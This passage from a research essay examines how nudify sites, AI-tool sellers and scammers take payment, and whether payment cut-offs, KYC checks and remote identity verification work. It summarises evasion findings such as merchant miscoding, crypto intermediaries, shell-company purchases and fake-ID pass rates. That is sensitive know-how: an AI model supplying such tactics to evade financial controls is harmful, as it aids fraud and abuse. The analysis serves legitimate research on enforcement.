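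About 35% of the video descriptions linked to other websites, and roughly half of these links led to payment or subscription pages, including PayPal, Patreon and OnlyFans. These companies probably have much more information about a seller than the Bitcoin ledger does. The same may be true of Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace where Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman studied sellers of AI-generated sexual images (*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*).

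Civitai, a platform for sharing AI models, lets users offer a reward for content they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 321 requests there for deepfakes of real people, and 289 of them targeted women. Only 24 of the 321 counted as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, so the number of deepfake requests is a poor measure of income from sexual abuse.

### How customers pay nudify sites

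Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudify sites by hand in July 2024 without buying anything. The sites' cheapest paid tiers averaged $0.31 per image. Four sites gave discounts of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency, and five accepted only cryptocurrency.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, carried out a much larger survey in 2026. Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites, which ISD scanned automatically for payment names, logos and code. The results look completely different:

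| Payment route | Gibson and colleagues: 20 sites, by hand | ISD: 181 sites, automated scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 17 (85%) | 24 (13%) |
| PayPal | 8 (40%) | 20 (11%) |
| Cards | 7 (35%) | Visa logo or name on 19 (10%) |

Nudify sites may still use cryptocurrency that scans miss. Many of them show payment options only late in the purchase, and some processors create a new wallet address for each customer. ISD's sample also included general image editors that lack safeguards. Scans can produce false matches too. ISD found references to the card processor Square on 39 sites, more than for any other company, but some of these might be the word "square", since image generators often offer a square format.

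ISD then examined 28 of the sites by hand and found that card logos could be misleading. A customer might see a Visa checkout, but the payment went through an intermediary that delivered cryptocurrency to the site. The customer's bank may then see only a purchase from a cryptocurrency company, so it has much less reason to suspect the payment, though it still knows the customer's name. The nudify site may also have no acquiring bank of its own.

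At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend in the messaging app Telegram. Apple or Google would have a record of the purchase, and Telegram would presumably know which seller received the Stars. As with a $20 API purchase, an investigator may need records from two companies to connect the buyer to the misuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind fake intimate images, lists only payment processors under "monetization", but app stores and Telegram seem to belong there too.

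One site with more than a million visits a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and also used "dealers", people who take payments through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, presumably keep a share, and pass on the rest. The site recruited them with a public form that promised $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Tracing a payment made this way would therefore lead to a dealer, who may be easy to identify but know little about who runs the site.

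Sites take payment in different ways, but some depend on the same companies. Gibson and colleagues found that the sites taking cryptocurrency used payment gateways, companies that handle these payments for merchants. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites for the publication Indicator and found that some accepted cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, sometimes with a company called Luxury Fintech as an intermediary. Such an intermediary could have records on several sites.

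### Estimating income from visitors and commissions

Lakatos also estimated the total turnover of nudify sites, which Indicator believed nobody had done before, and put it in the millions of dollars. Researchers who can't see a site's accounts can use its web traffic to make this kind of estimate:

income = visitors × share who pay × average spending

Outsiders usually know how many people visit these sites, but not what share of them pay or how much. The 181 sites ISD studied had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month. If 0.1% of them paid $10 each, the sites would earn $401,000 a month. If 1% paid $20 each, they would earn about $8 million. Both sets of assumptions seem plausible, but the second gives 20 times as much income as the first.

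Even the visitor count is only a rough guide to demand. ISD included face-swapping and general editing tools, so some of those visitors probably came for other purposes. Someone who tried several sites may also appear in the total more than once.

Some sites reveal more about their income when they recruit affiliates, people who earn a commission for sending them customers. ISD found one that claimed to have paid affiliates over $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, the customers they referred spent at least $6.5 million. This is probably better evidence than a traffic estimate because it is based on a stated payment total, but the site made the claim in an advert for new affiliates, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

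### Do scammers earn more when they buy AI?

The largest estimates come from companies that sell blockchain tracing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, one of these companies, Chainalysis, found that scam operations that had sent cryptocurrency to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 each for operations that hadn't.

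It would be easy to conclude that AI makes scams more than four times as profitable, but the comparison doesn't show this. Large operations buy more of everything, including AI. Imagine that AI has no effect at all, and that large operations earn $5 million each while small ones earn $500,000. If 60% of the AI buyers are large and only 5% of the others are, the averages are:

- AI buyers: 0.6 × $5 million + 0.4 × $0.5 million = $3.2 million
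- Others: 0.05 × $5 million + 0.95 × $0.5 million = $725,000

The invented figures produce almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis reported, without any benefit from AI. Tracing could widen the gap further, because a company that has found more of an operation's addresses will see more of its income and is also more likely to notice a payment to an AI seller. Scammers who pay for ChatGPT by card are counted in the group without AI, because those payments don't appear on the blockchain. AI may well make scams more profitable, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

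A better test would follow the same operations over time:

effect ≈ (buyers' income after − before) − (similar non-buyers' income after − before)

Even then, a scammer might buy AI because the operation was already about to expand. To run this test, outside researchers would need the addresses in each operation, the list of AI sellers, the purchase dates and the rules Chainalysis used to group addresses. They could then repeat the calculation from the public ledger and check a sample of the groups against court records or exchange files.

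The headline totals also change a lot. ForkLog (2026) reports that Chainalysis had counted $14 billion in scam payments for 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more addresses. Chainalysis had earlier raised its 2024 figure from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, and the same percentage increase would bring the 2025 figure to almost exactly $17 billion. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) shows that its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. Such revisions are normal as more addresses are found, and Chainalysis is open about them. But it sells tracing, so it benefits when people believe that cryptocurrency crime is large and that tracing can measure it.

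### From a group of sites to an operator

Researchers have had more success linking sites to each other than finding out who runs them. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of web addresses with identical browser icons, which suggests common ownership. It also found links through shared servers and contact emails. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) compared the payment pages of four nudify brands and found that three used the same image and title. Older copies of one brand's sites, Clothoff's, also listed a company that appeared on the sites of two other brands.

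These links sometimes lead to an organisation. ISD identified 14 companies, registered in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One popular site had registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law, and it used separate companies to collect the money and provide the service. A payment processor that knew only the company collecting the money might not find the people behind the company providing the service.

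The academic studies can't show whether tracing could have identified the operators, because Lin, Han and their colleagues chose not to identify anyone. Police could take the same addresses to an exchange or payment processor.

None of these income studies measures deterrence either, because none compares sellers before and after their payment risks changed. Counting closures would be misleading. By March 2024, only four of the nine criminal services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked, but three of the other five stopped because OpenAI retired the models they depended on. WormGPT's seller blamed media pressure for its closure, yet its storefront was still accessible in June.

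Higher payment fees alone probably wouldn't deter many nudify sites, judging by the commissions they pay affiliates. Gibson and colleagues found sites that gave affiliates between 25% and 50% of revenue. On a $100 sale with a 40% commission, raising card fees from 2% to 10% would reduce what the site keeps from $58 to $50, before its other costs. Most sites could probably absorb that, so payment companies would have to threaten their sales to deter them.

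## What happens when payment companies cut off a seller

A bank or payment processor can threaten a site's sales by refusing to serve it. US attorneys general have asked payment companies to cut off sellers of deepfake tools, and in 2025 a processor stopped serving Civitai, a platform for sharing AI image models. The best evidence about what happens next comes from sellers of counterfeit medicines and software, who lost many of their merchant accounts in 2011 and 2012. Researchers were regularly placing orders with these sellers at the time, so they could record which ones found a new bank.

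### Counterfeit sellers and their banks

Earlier work by McCoy and colleagues (2011) found that three acquiring banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. Few banks accept such risky customers, so the researchers suggested that losing a bank might hurt a seller badly. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting too much from cutting off payments, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and much spam doesn't sell anything directly.

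The first cut-off seemed to support the warning. In February 2011 a Latvian bank, DnB Nord Banka, closed nearly all its accounts of this kind, but the medicine sellers carried on through other banks in Latvia, Azerbaijan, Mauritius and Georgia.

*Priceless* then tested the idea on a larger scale. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. These businesses take the orders and pay independent advertisers a commission for bringing in customers. Over about two years the researchers tried to place 676 orders by Visa card, and 429 went through. The card-issuing banks told them which acquiring bank and merchant account had received each payment.

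Meanwhile, trademark owners had started to complain about particular accounts. A complaint worked like this:

1. The trademark owner buys something from a suspect site.
2. It sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank.
3. The network tells the bank to deal with the seller. A bank that doesn't can face rising fines, and ultimately lose the right to provide merchant accounts.
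4. The bank closes the account. In all but a handful of cases, the researchers saw the account disappear within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues obtained details of about 170 complaints. They looked at what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its merchant accounts went out of use. The table compares 48 accounts that had drawn a complaint with 185 that, as far as the researchers knew, had not.

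| Result of the next purchase | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked, same bank | 36% | 10% | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Worked, different bank | 45% | 69% | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

The clearest effect was that sellers had to change banks. After a complaint, 10% of the next purchases went through the same bank, compared with 36% when there was no complaint. But purchases failed at almost the same overall rate in both groups, and for medicines the rate was lower after complaints. Most sellers therefore switched banks instead of stopping, at least in the short run.

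Software sellers seem to have suffered more, since purchases failed after a complaint for 38% of accounts, though that is only six of 16. If complaints had no effect and the 14 software failures were spread at random across all 60 software accounts, six or more would be in the complaint group about 11% of the time. The table alone is therefore weak evidence that the complaints stopped software sales.

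The comparison has other problems. Trademark owners chose their targets, and accounts in the no-complaint group may have closed because of other pressure, such as too many refunds. Some orders may also have failed because the seller recognised the researchers and refused to serve them, while still serving everyone else.

The sellers' messages to their own advertisers are more convincing. In late November 2011, OEMPay, a programme selling counterfeit software, announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. That was an exaggeration, because some survived. A Latvian bank that several of the programmes used had also collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. McCoy and colleagues still conclude that the campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit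 software, and the forum posts make this believable.

### Why persistence worked better

In the software campaign, unlike the medicine complaints, one large software company went after every programme that sold counterfeit software and complained again whenever a programme found a new account. Even a bank that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept a seller whose account was sure to cause trouble within weeks.

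A simple calculation shows why the repetition matters. Suppose an account lasts *T* days and the seller then needs *d* days to replace it. The seller can take card payments for a fraction of the time equal to

*T* / (*T* + *d*)

If replacing a closed account takes 21 days and each account lasts a year, the seller is open for business about 95% of the time. If complaints close each account after 30 days, this falls to 59%. These durations are illustrative. The seller may also forfeit revenue the bank has held back. McCoy and colleagues say this loss could exceed $1 million, while the test purchase behind a complaint cost a few tens of dollars.

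Scattered complaints are less effective because a seller can hold several accounts at once. The medicine programme 33Drugs used four banks over six months, so losing one might not have interrupted its sales. Customers can also switch sellers, so if a complaint closes one programme out of ten, the other nine may get its business. It therefore helps to target all of them together.

### How the sellers adapted

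After Visa put medicine sellers in a high-risk category in June 2011, some sellers disguised what they were selling. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of the medicine purchases had the correct code for the merchant's line of business. In its last two months, nearly 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. Other sellers ran payments through other businesses, including a car rental agency in Spain. These tricks made the sellers harder to find, but they also made them more vulnerable because miscoding breaks the card networks' rules. A bank that noticed it could close the account without waiting for a trademark complaint.

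Other sellers tried to keep investigators out. Fourteen medicine programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, and some demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed after a programme started asking for photo ID.

Two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, and no other owner had organised a similar campaign. Sellers who lost card payments altogether tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin. According to McCoy and colleagues, these alternatives did not work well for software sellers, probably because most customers wanted to pay by card.

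### PayPal and attacks for hire

A small AI seller may have more in common with a "booter", a site that knocks other websites offline for a fee. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) found that booters charged from $2.50 to $18.99 a month and that most took PayPal. The researchers monitored 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal. PayPal froze the accounts it found in breach of its rules and looked for others.

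The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about eight days to three, and the share of time that booters couldn't take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the rest added another way to pay, usually Bitcoin. The study had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway, and the researchers couldn't see any booter's income. But many booters kept opening PayPal accounts even though they were losing the money in them, which suggests that Bitcoin wasn't an equally good replacement.

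*Understanding eWhoring* (2019) describes something similar among fraudsters who sell sexual images while pretending to be the person in them. When PayPal closed their accounts, many moved to Amazon gift cards and made less money. But PayPal remained one of their most common payment methods, and they traded advice on avoiding its checks.

*Stress Testing the Booters* also argues that payments from ordinary consumers to criminals are easier to disrupt than payments between criminals. If so, cut-offs should hurt nudify sites more than sellers of criminal chatbots, whose customers are used to cryptocurrency. But nudify sites can probably cope with cut-offs more easily than counterfeiters could in 2012, because many already accept cryptocurrency and some take cards through an intermediary. A complaint about one of those card payments would lead to the intermediary, which may also have many lawful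 customers.

Cut-offs can also make attribution harder. If PayPal had closed the website's account early in the Cumberland case, the customer in Banja Luka might have paid in a way that did not record a name. Investigators who know about a seller therefore have a reason to obtain its payment records before anyone cuts it off.

### The attorneys general's letter

State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay on August 22, 2025. They asked how the companies find and remove sellers of deepfake tools and non-consensual sexual images, and whether the companies would commit to doing more. The National Association of Attorneys General counts 47 signatories from both parties.

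The letter says that the companies should look for these sellers themselves instead of waiting for reports. But it has no legal force, sets no deadline and lists no sites, which makes it easier to agree with and then do little about than the software company's complaints in 2011. Those complaints identified particular accounts, and a bank that ignored them risked a fine.

Mastercard told Payments Dive that it has "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigates specific instances it sees or hears about. The other five companies did not immediately respond to the publication, though they may have answered the attorneys general privately. In May 2026, the women's rights group UltraViolet and 53 other organisations wrote to the attorneys general that payment processors and search companies had ignored the request (UltraViolet, 2026). The signatories are campaigners, and their letter gives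 no figures on how many sellers the processors had dropped.

The surveys of nudify sites from July 2024 and 2026 can't show whether payment companies acted on the letter, because the surveys covered different sites and looked for payment options in different ways. A proper test would follow the same sites over time, record the date each one lost or regained a payment method, and compare their traffic with that of similar sites that kept their payment methods.

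*It Takes a Forum* (2026) provides part of the evidence needed to test whether payment cutoffs reduce an app's use. It tracks 3,683 Reddit posts that mention nudify apps, and mentions of one app declined after terms of service changed in October 2025. But it doesn't connect the decline to payments, and people can stop discussing an app while still using it.

App stores offer a clearer example of sellers losing access and getting it back. An app that Apple or Google removes loses new downloads and a convenient way to collect money. UltraViolet reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 47 nudify apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's in January 2026. Apple removed 27 and Google removed 31, but many of Google's later returned. In April, about 40% of the apps that came up in searches for words like "nudify" could still show women nude or barely dressed. Users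 who lost one app could find another with the same search. Similarly scattered action had been less effective against counterfeit medicines.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai's users buy a virtual currency called Buzz, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar, and spend it on generating images or on rewards for content they want. The site hosts a lot of lawful material, but 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* notes that 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using the site to make non-consensual sexual images.

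Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users on May 20 that the company's payment processor was about to leave, and encouraged them to stock up on Buzz and buy annual memberships while they could still pay by card. The processor left a day early, and users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and US bank transfers the following week, and said it had enough money to last for months. It also warned that the pool of money for creators would probably shrink in June.

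Civitai lost its payment processor even though it had already tightened its rules to satisfy payment companies. Some users asked why it didn't bring the old rules back, and Civitai answered that specialist processors wouldn't talk to it without the new ones. Later in May it banned all content depicting real people, which it described as a requirement for continuing those talks, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

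The pressure therefore changed the site's rules, including one that directly concerned deepfakes. Enforcement is harder to judge. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* reports that users kept posting paid requests for images of real people after Civitai banned such requests in August 2024. Some of these requests were still on the site when the paper came out in January 2026, months after the wider ban, although they could have been old posts that nobody had removed.

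By October 2025, Civitai was taking cards again on a separate site called Civitai Green, which allows only safe-for-work material. It kept adult image generation on its main site, where users had to pay for it with a different kind of Buzz (Civitai, 2025). The processor's decision thus seems to have separated card payments from adult content, but it didn't end Civitai's adult business.

No one appears to have published a comparison of Civitai's sales or deepfake requests before and after the cut-off. The data in *A Marketplace* would make a good baseline, but they end in January 2025, four months before the cut-off, and the paper leaves the effect of outside pressure to future research. The data suggest that money was a small part of the motive for many creators, who may well continue unpaid. Users offered an average of $6 per request for adult content, and transfers for these requests came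 to about $13,800 over 14 months. The true total was higher because some users also paid each other privately.

### Where the models and users went

Some of Civitai's content moved even before the processor left. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models advertised for uses that at least one major hosting site restricts or prohibits. Many of these models appeared on another site, CivArchive, on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. CivArchive publishes no content rules and links to model files stored elsewhere. *Monet* found that about 12% of the models it studied were still accessible after a ban on their original site. The study's definition covers a lot of ordinary pornography, so this figure does not measure abuse.

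*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 deepfake models, which imitate real people, on Civitai. It cites a report that about 5,000 moved to Hugging Face, a general platform for sharing AI models, after the ban. If the two counts cover the same kind of model, roughly 15% moved there, and the rest may be on other sites or on people's own computers. By one count, users had downloaded deepfake models from Civitai almost 15 million times, and cutting off payments does not remove those copies.

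Finding a new host may have become harder when other sites came under the same pressure. In July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, a rival, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models and also blamed payment processors. This somewhat resembles the software campaign of 2011, in which every seller faced trouble at once. But people sharing free models need only a host, not the income that counterfeit software sellers needed to pay advertisers.

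The most careful study of displacement in this area is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), though payment companies may not have caused the shutdown it covers. The deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025 after an unnamed "critical service provider" dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The study examines the combined effect of the two events on deepfake activity on three other sites.

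They couldn't simply compare activity before and after, because it might have been growing anyway. Instead they used a synthetic control. They found a weighted mix of other kinds of pornography on each site that had closely followed deepfake activity in the past, and used it to predict what would have happened without the two events:

effect = actual deepfake posts − predicted deepfake posts

If the shutdown and the new law had discouraged people, deepfake activity should have fallen below the prediction. On all three sites, it stayed at or above the prediction, and new posts and requests increased. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved rather than stopped.

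That is probably right, but their method can't show that the new posts came from former MrDeepfakes users. On one site, the rise began before either event. AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which could have made deepfake posts grow faster than other pornography even if no users had migrated. The results are stronger evidence that the shutdown didn't reduce activity elsewhere than that it caused the increase.

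Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also review earlier attempts to cut off the income of harmful sites, which they say had limited deterrent effects because sites and creators found other sources of money. The campaign against counterfeit software is an exception, but it had a well-funded complainant who kept going. No one is in quite the same position to pursue nudify sites. A victim usually doesn't know which site made an image, and researchers are often reluctant to pay these sites. A regulator or a funded charity could make the test purchases, using pictures of consenting adults, and report each new merchant account as it appears.

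### When lawful sellers lose their accounts

The main objection to payment cut-offs is that they let private companies restrict trade that the law allows. A seller that loses card payments may lose most of its business without a court ever considering the case. Civitai made this complaint, saying that payment companies treat AI platforms as high risk even when their adult content is legal and moderated.

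Payment companies do drop lawful sellers. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) reports that payment apps freeze or close sex workers' accounts whether or not the service was legal, although US law doesn't require them to. Banks that close such accounts often keep the money in them. 404 Media's *Stripe cuts off platform used by dominatrixes wishtender* describes how the processor Stripe dropped WishTender, a wish-list site popular with sex workers. WishTender blamed a policy change without giving details, but Stripe had recently added "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses.

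A processor's incentives make such mistakes likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that it earns $5,000 a year from a site and sees a 1% chance that the site will lead to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so the processor is better off dropping a site it thinks is 99% likely to be harmless. The site bears almost all the cost of the mistake. Raising the fines would make processors more careful about nudify sites but also make them drop more lawful sites.

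It can also be hard to find out who made the decision. In July 2025, after an Australian campaign group pressured payment companies, the game store Steam removed some adult games, and a smaller store, itch.io, hid its adult games from search. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores, and that it allows lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that processors had cited a Mastercard rule about sales that could damage Mastercard's brand. Both accounts could be true, because a card network's broad rule can lead a cautious processor to demand removals that the network never asked for, leaving the seller with nobody to appeal to.

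US policy on refusing customers is inconsistent. In August 2025, the same month as the attorneys general's letter, President Trump signed an order against banks that refuse customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. It told banking regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance where it could lead to such refusals. A bank can still drop a seller that breaks the law, but it isn't always clear whether a nudify service does. The Take It Down Act bans publishing the images, so it's debatable whether a company that sells only the tool breaks the law, particularly if it calls itself a general photo editor.

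Complaints like those of 2011 would reduce this problem somewhat, because they depend on a test purchase from a particular seller. A complainant could show a bank that a site undresses the person in a photograph without asking for consent, and the site could dispute the evidence. Civitai's processor seems to have made a much broader judgement. It dropped the site even after the site had changed its rules, and it cut off people making landscapes and cartoons along with those making deepfakes.

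## How well identity checks and money tracing work in finance

Payment companies can drop a seller only if they know who the seller is, and investigators need the same information to find a suspect. Finance has tried to collect this information for decades through know-your-customer (KYC) checks and anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, so its record gives some idea of what AI companies could expect from similar tools. Researchers posing as customers have often got past the checks, and authorities seize only a tiny share of criminal money. But investigators make heavy use of the records that the checks and rules produce, and low seizure rates don't prove that the rules fail to deter crime.

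### Buying an anonymous company

A shell company is a legal entity with no real business. It can hold a bank account, rent servers and receive an AI company's invoices, and its owner stays hidden unless someone has recorded their identity. FATF's rules require authorities to be able to identify the real owner. In practice, this depends mostly on corporate service providers, firms that register companies for customers, sometimes for as little as a few hundred dollars.

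Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that set up companies ask who their customers are. Around 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company for reasons of tax, liability and confidentiality, and most asked which identity documents the provider would need.

The rest of the email had 12 versions. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a small, rich country such as Sweden or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Because the versions were assigned to providers at random, large differences in the replies should come from differences between the emails.

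Of all the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo ID. Some 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The table shows results for six email versions sent to the international sample, as shares of all emails.

| Version of the email | Sent | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
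|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,118 | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Cites FATF's rules | 391 | 49% | 9% | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Also mentions penalties | 383 | 50% | 8% | 16% | 19% | 8% |
| Offers extra payment for confidentiality | 381 | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |

Citing the rules made almost no difference, so providers' ignorance of them was probably not the main problem. The terrorism profile had the clearest effect. It got fewer replies, and the share of providers offering a company without asking for any documents fell from 9% to 5%. The corruption profile also got fewer replies, but just as many offers that required no documents.

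Fewer providers asked the corrupt-looking consultant for certified ID, which worried Findley and his co-authors, but most of the fall seems to come from providers that didn't answer. Among those that replied, 33% asked him for certified ID, compared with 34% for the ordinary consultant and 37% for the terrorism profile. Some of the providers that didn't answer may have been avoiding a suspicious customer, but this can't explain most of the silence in the study. When the researchers sent a harmless question to international providers that had never replied, 91% ignored that too.

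The providers' average performance matters less than it might seem, because a criminal needs only one careless provider. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails led to an offer without documents. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one such offer from 30 emails would be

1 − (1 − 0.084)³⁰ ≈ 93%

Providers in tax havens did much better, making about one such offer for every 25 emails, compared with one for every eight in rich countries. Even at the tax-haven rate, a buyer who sent 30 emails would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one offer. These checks can block a determined buyer only if nearly every provider carries them out.

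The good results in tax havens suggest that enforcement can work. Rich countries had pressed these places to tighten their rules, and in several of them, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no provider offered a company without documents. In the United States, which didn't regulate these firms, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for certified ID. When the email to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure, offers without documents fell from 11% to 8%. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law, while firms in rich countries complied less.

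An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers never bought a company. A provider that said it needed no documents might have asked for some before finishing the paperwork, and one that asked for a passport might have accepted a forgery.

A second round in 2020 and 2021 tested whether stricter laws had helped. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* and found no sign that providers had become more careful. Their performance may even have declined, though the results were preliminary. FATF's executive secretary was also critical, saying in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate", because so many banks just ticked boxes.

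### Opening a bank account for a shell company

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, and banks face far stricter supervision than company-formation firms. Under AML rules, banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", which means looking harder at customers who seem more likely to commit crimes. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts to test whether they do this.

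According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, the researchers sent 15,563 requests to about 5,000 banks, waiting at least three months before contacting the same bank again. They signalled risk mainly through where the company was registered. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea suggested corruption, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Some emails also demanded secrecy or mentioned the rules. The researchers varied the company's stated business from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks would bend the rules for a richer customer.

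Banks answered 22.7% of the requests. They treated most of the profiles much alike, and the amount of money made no significant difference. Demands for secrecy and the Pakistani profile led to more refusals, but banks didn't ask these customers for more identification. They seem to have simply accepted or refused each customer, then followed the same procedure with everyone they accepted.

The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict these results, and the scholars wrongly expected banks to react strongly to risk. Findley and his co-authors think that banks rely on "scripts", standard routines that employees follow whoever the customer is. This explanation seems plausible, because a bank that only wanted profit should have been more interested in the $30 million company.

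Even when asked for identification, a shell company might have been able to hide its real owner by sending a hired director's passport. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), a summary by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that about a third of the replies asking for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the real owner.

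Most banks didn't reply, which makes the findings less certain. Before the experiment, about 75% of the banks had ignored a harmless question, so silence usually wasn't a reaction to risk. Still, banks that answer emails from foreign strangers may differ from those that don't. A bank could also investigate more carefully after the first exchange. The study is strong evidence that banks don't adjust their opening questions to the customer, but weaker evidence about how many suspicious companies end up with accounts.

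### Remote checks of documents and faces

Findley and his colleagues measured whether firms ask for identification. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested online identity checks, which are closer to the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use. An online check has up to three parts: software decides whether the document is genuine, compares its photo with a selfie, and looks for signs that the selfie shows a mask, a printed picture or a screen instead of a live person.

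The document check was the weakest. In an earlier round, DHS gave 12 systems 1,000 genuine US identity cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that an official called the error rates "quite large" and said DHS withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters.

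The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven systems for validating ID documents in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of them accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum standard. One system accepted 13.8% of fakes, though it rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. The best system, made by Microblink, accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to the company's own *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*.

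The gap between a good and a bad system matters a great deal to someone who can try repeatedly. If a system accepts a share *a* of fakes and each attempt is independent, a forger needs on average 1/*a* attempts:

| Share of fakes accepted | Chance of success within five attempts | Average attempts needed | Average cost at $15 a forgery (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% | 52% | 7 | $109 |
| 0.88% | 4% | 114 | $1,705 |

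In the earlier model of misuse, this cost is part of *c*, the price of setting up an account. The weaker system would barely affect a reseller who can spread $109 over many customers, while the stronger one might make some accounts unprofitable. Real attempts aren't independent, however, because a forger can reuse a design that works and a company can block someone after a few failures.

Matching faces to documents is a much more mature technology. In 2025, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Impostors demographically similar to the person on the document raised the median system's false match rate elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptable. The best rates were still very low, with the vendor Shufti reporting 50 false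 matches in 250,000 such attempts, or 0.02%.

DHS tested systems that check whether a user is a live person, with mixed results. Six were "active" systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 were "passive" ones, which don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, letting through 1.7% of them. One active system stopped every attack but wrongly rejected about 6% of real users.

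A criminal doesn't have to beat all three parts. Someone who puts their own photo on a false document can take a real selfie, so only the document check can catch them. If the document is genuine but stolen, only the selfie and the test for a live person can catch them. A person who takes the check for somebody else, using their own passport and face, should pass all three parts. No improvement in the software would solve that, though a limit on reusing an ID, like OpenAI's, would help.

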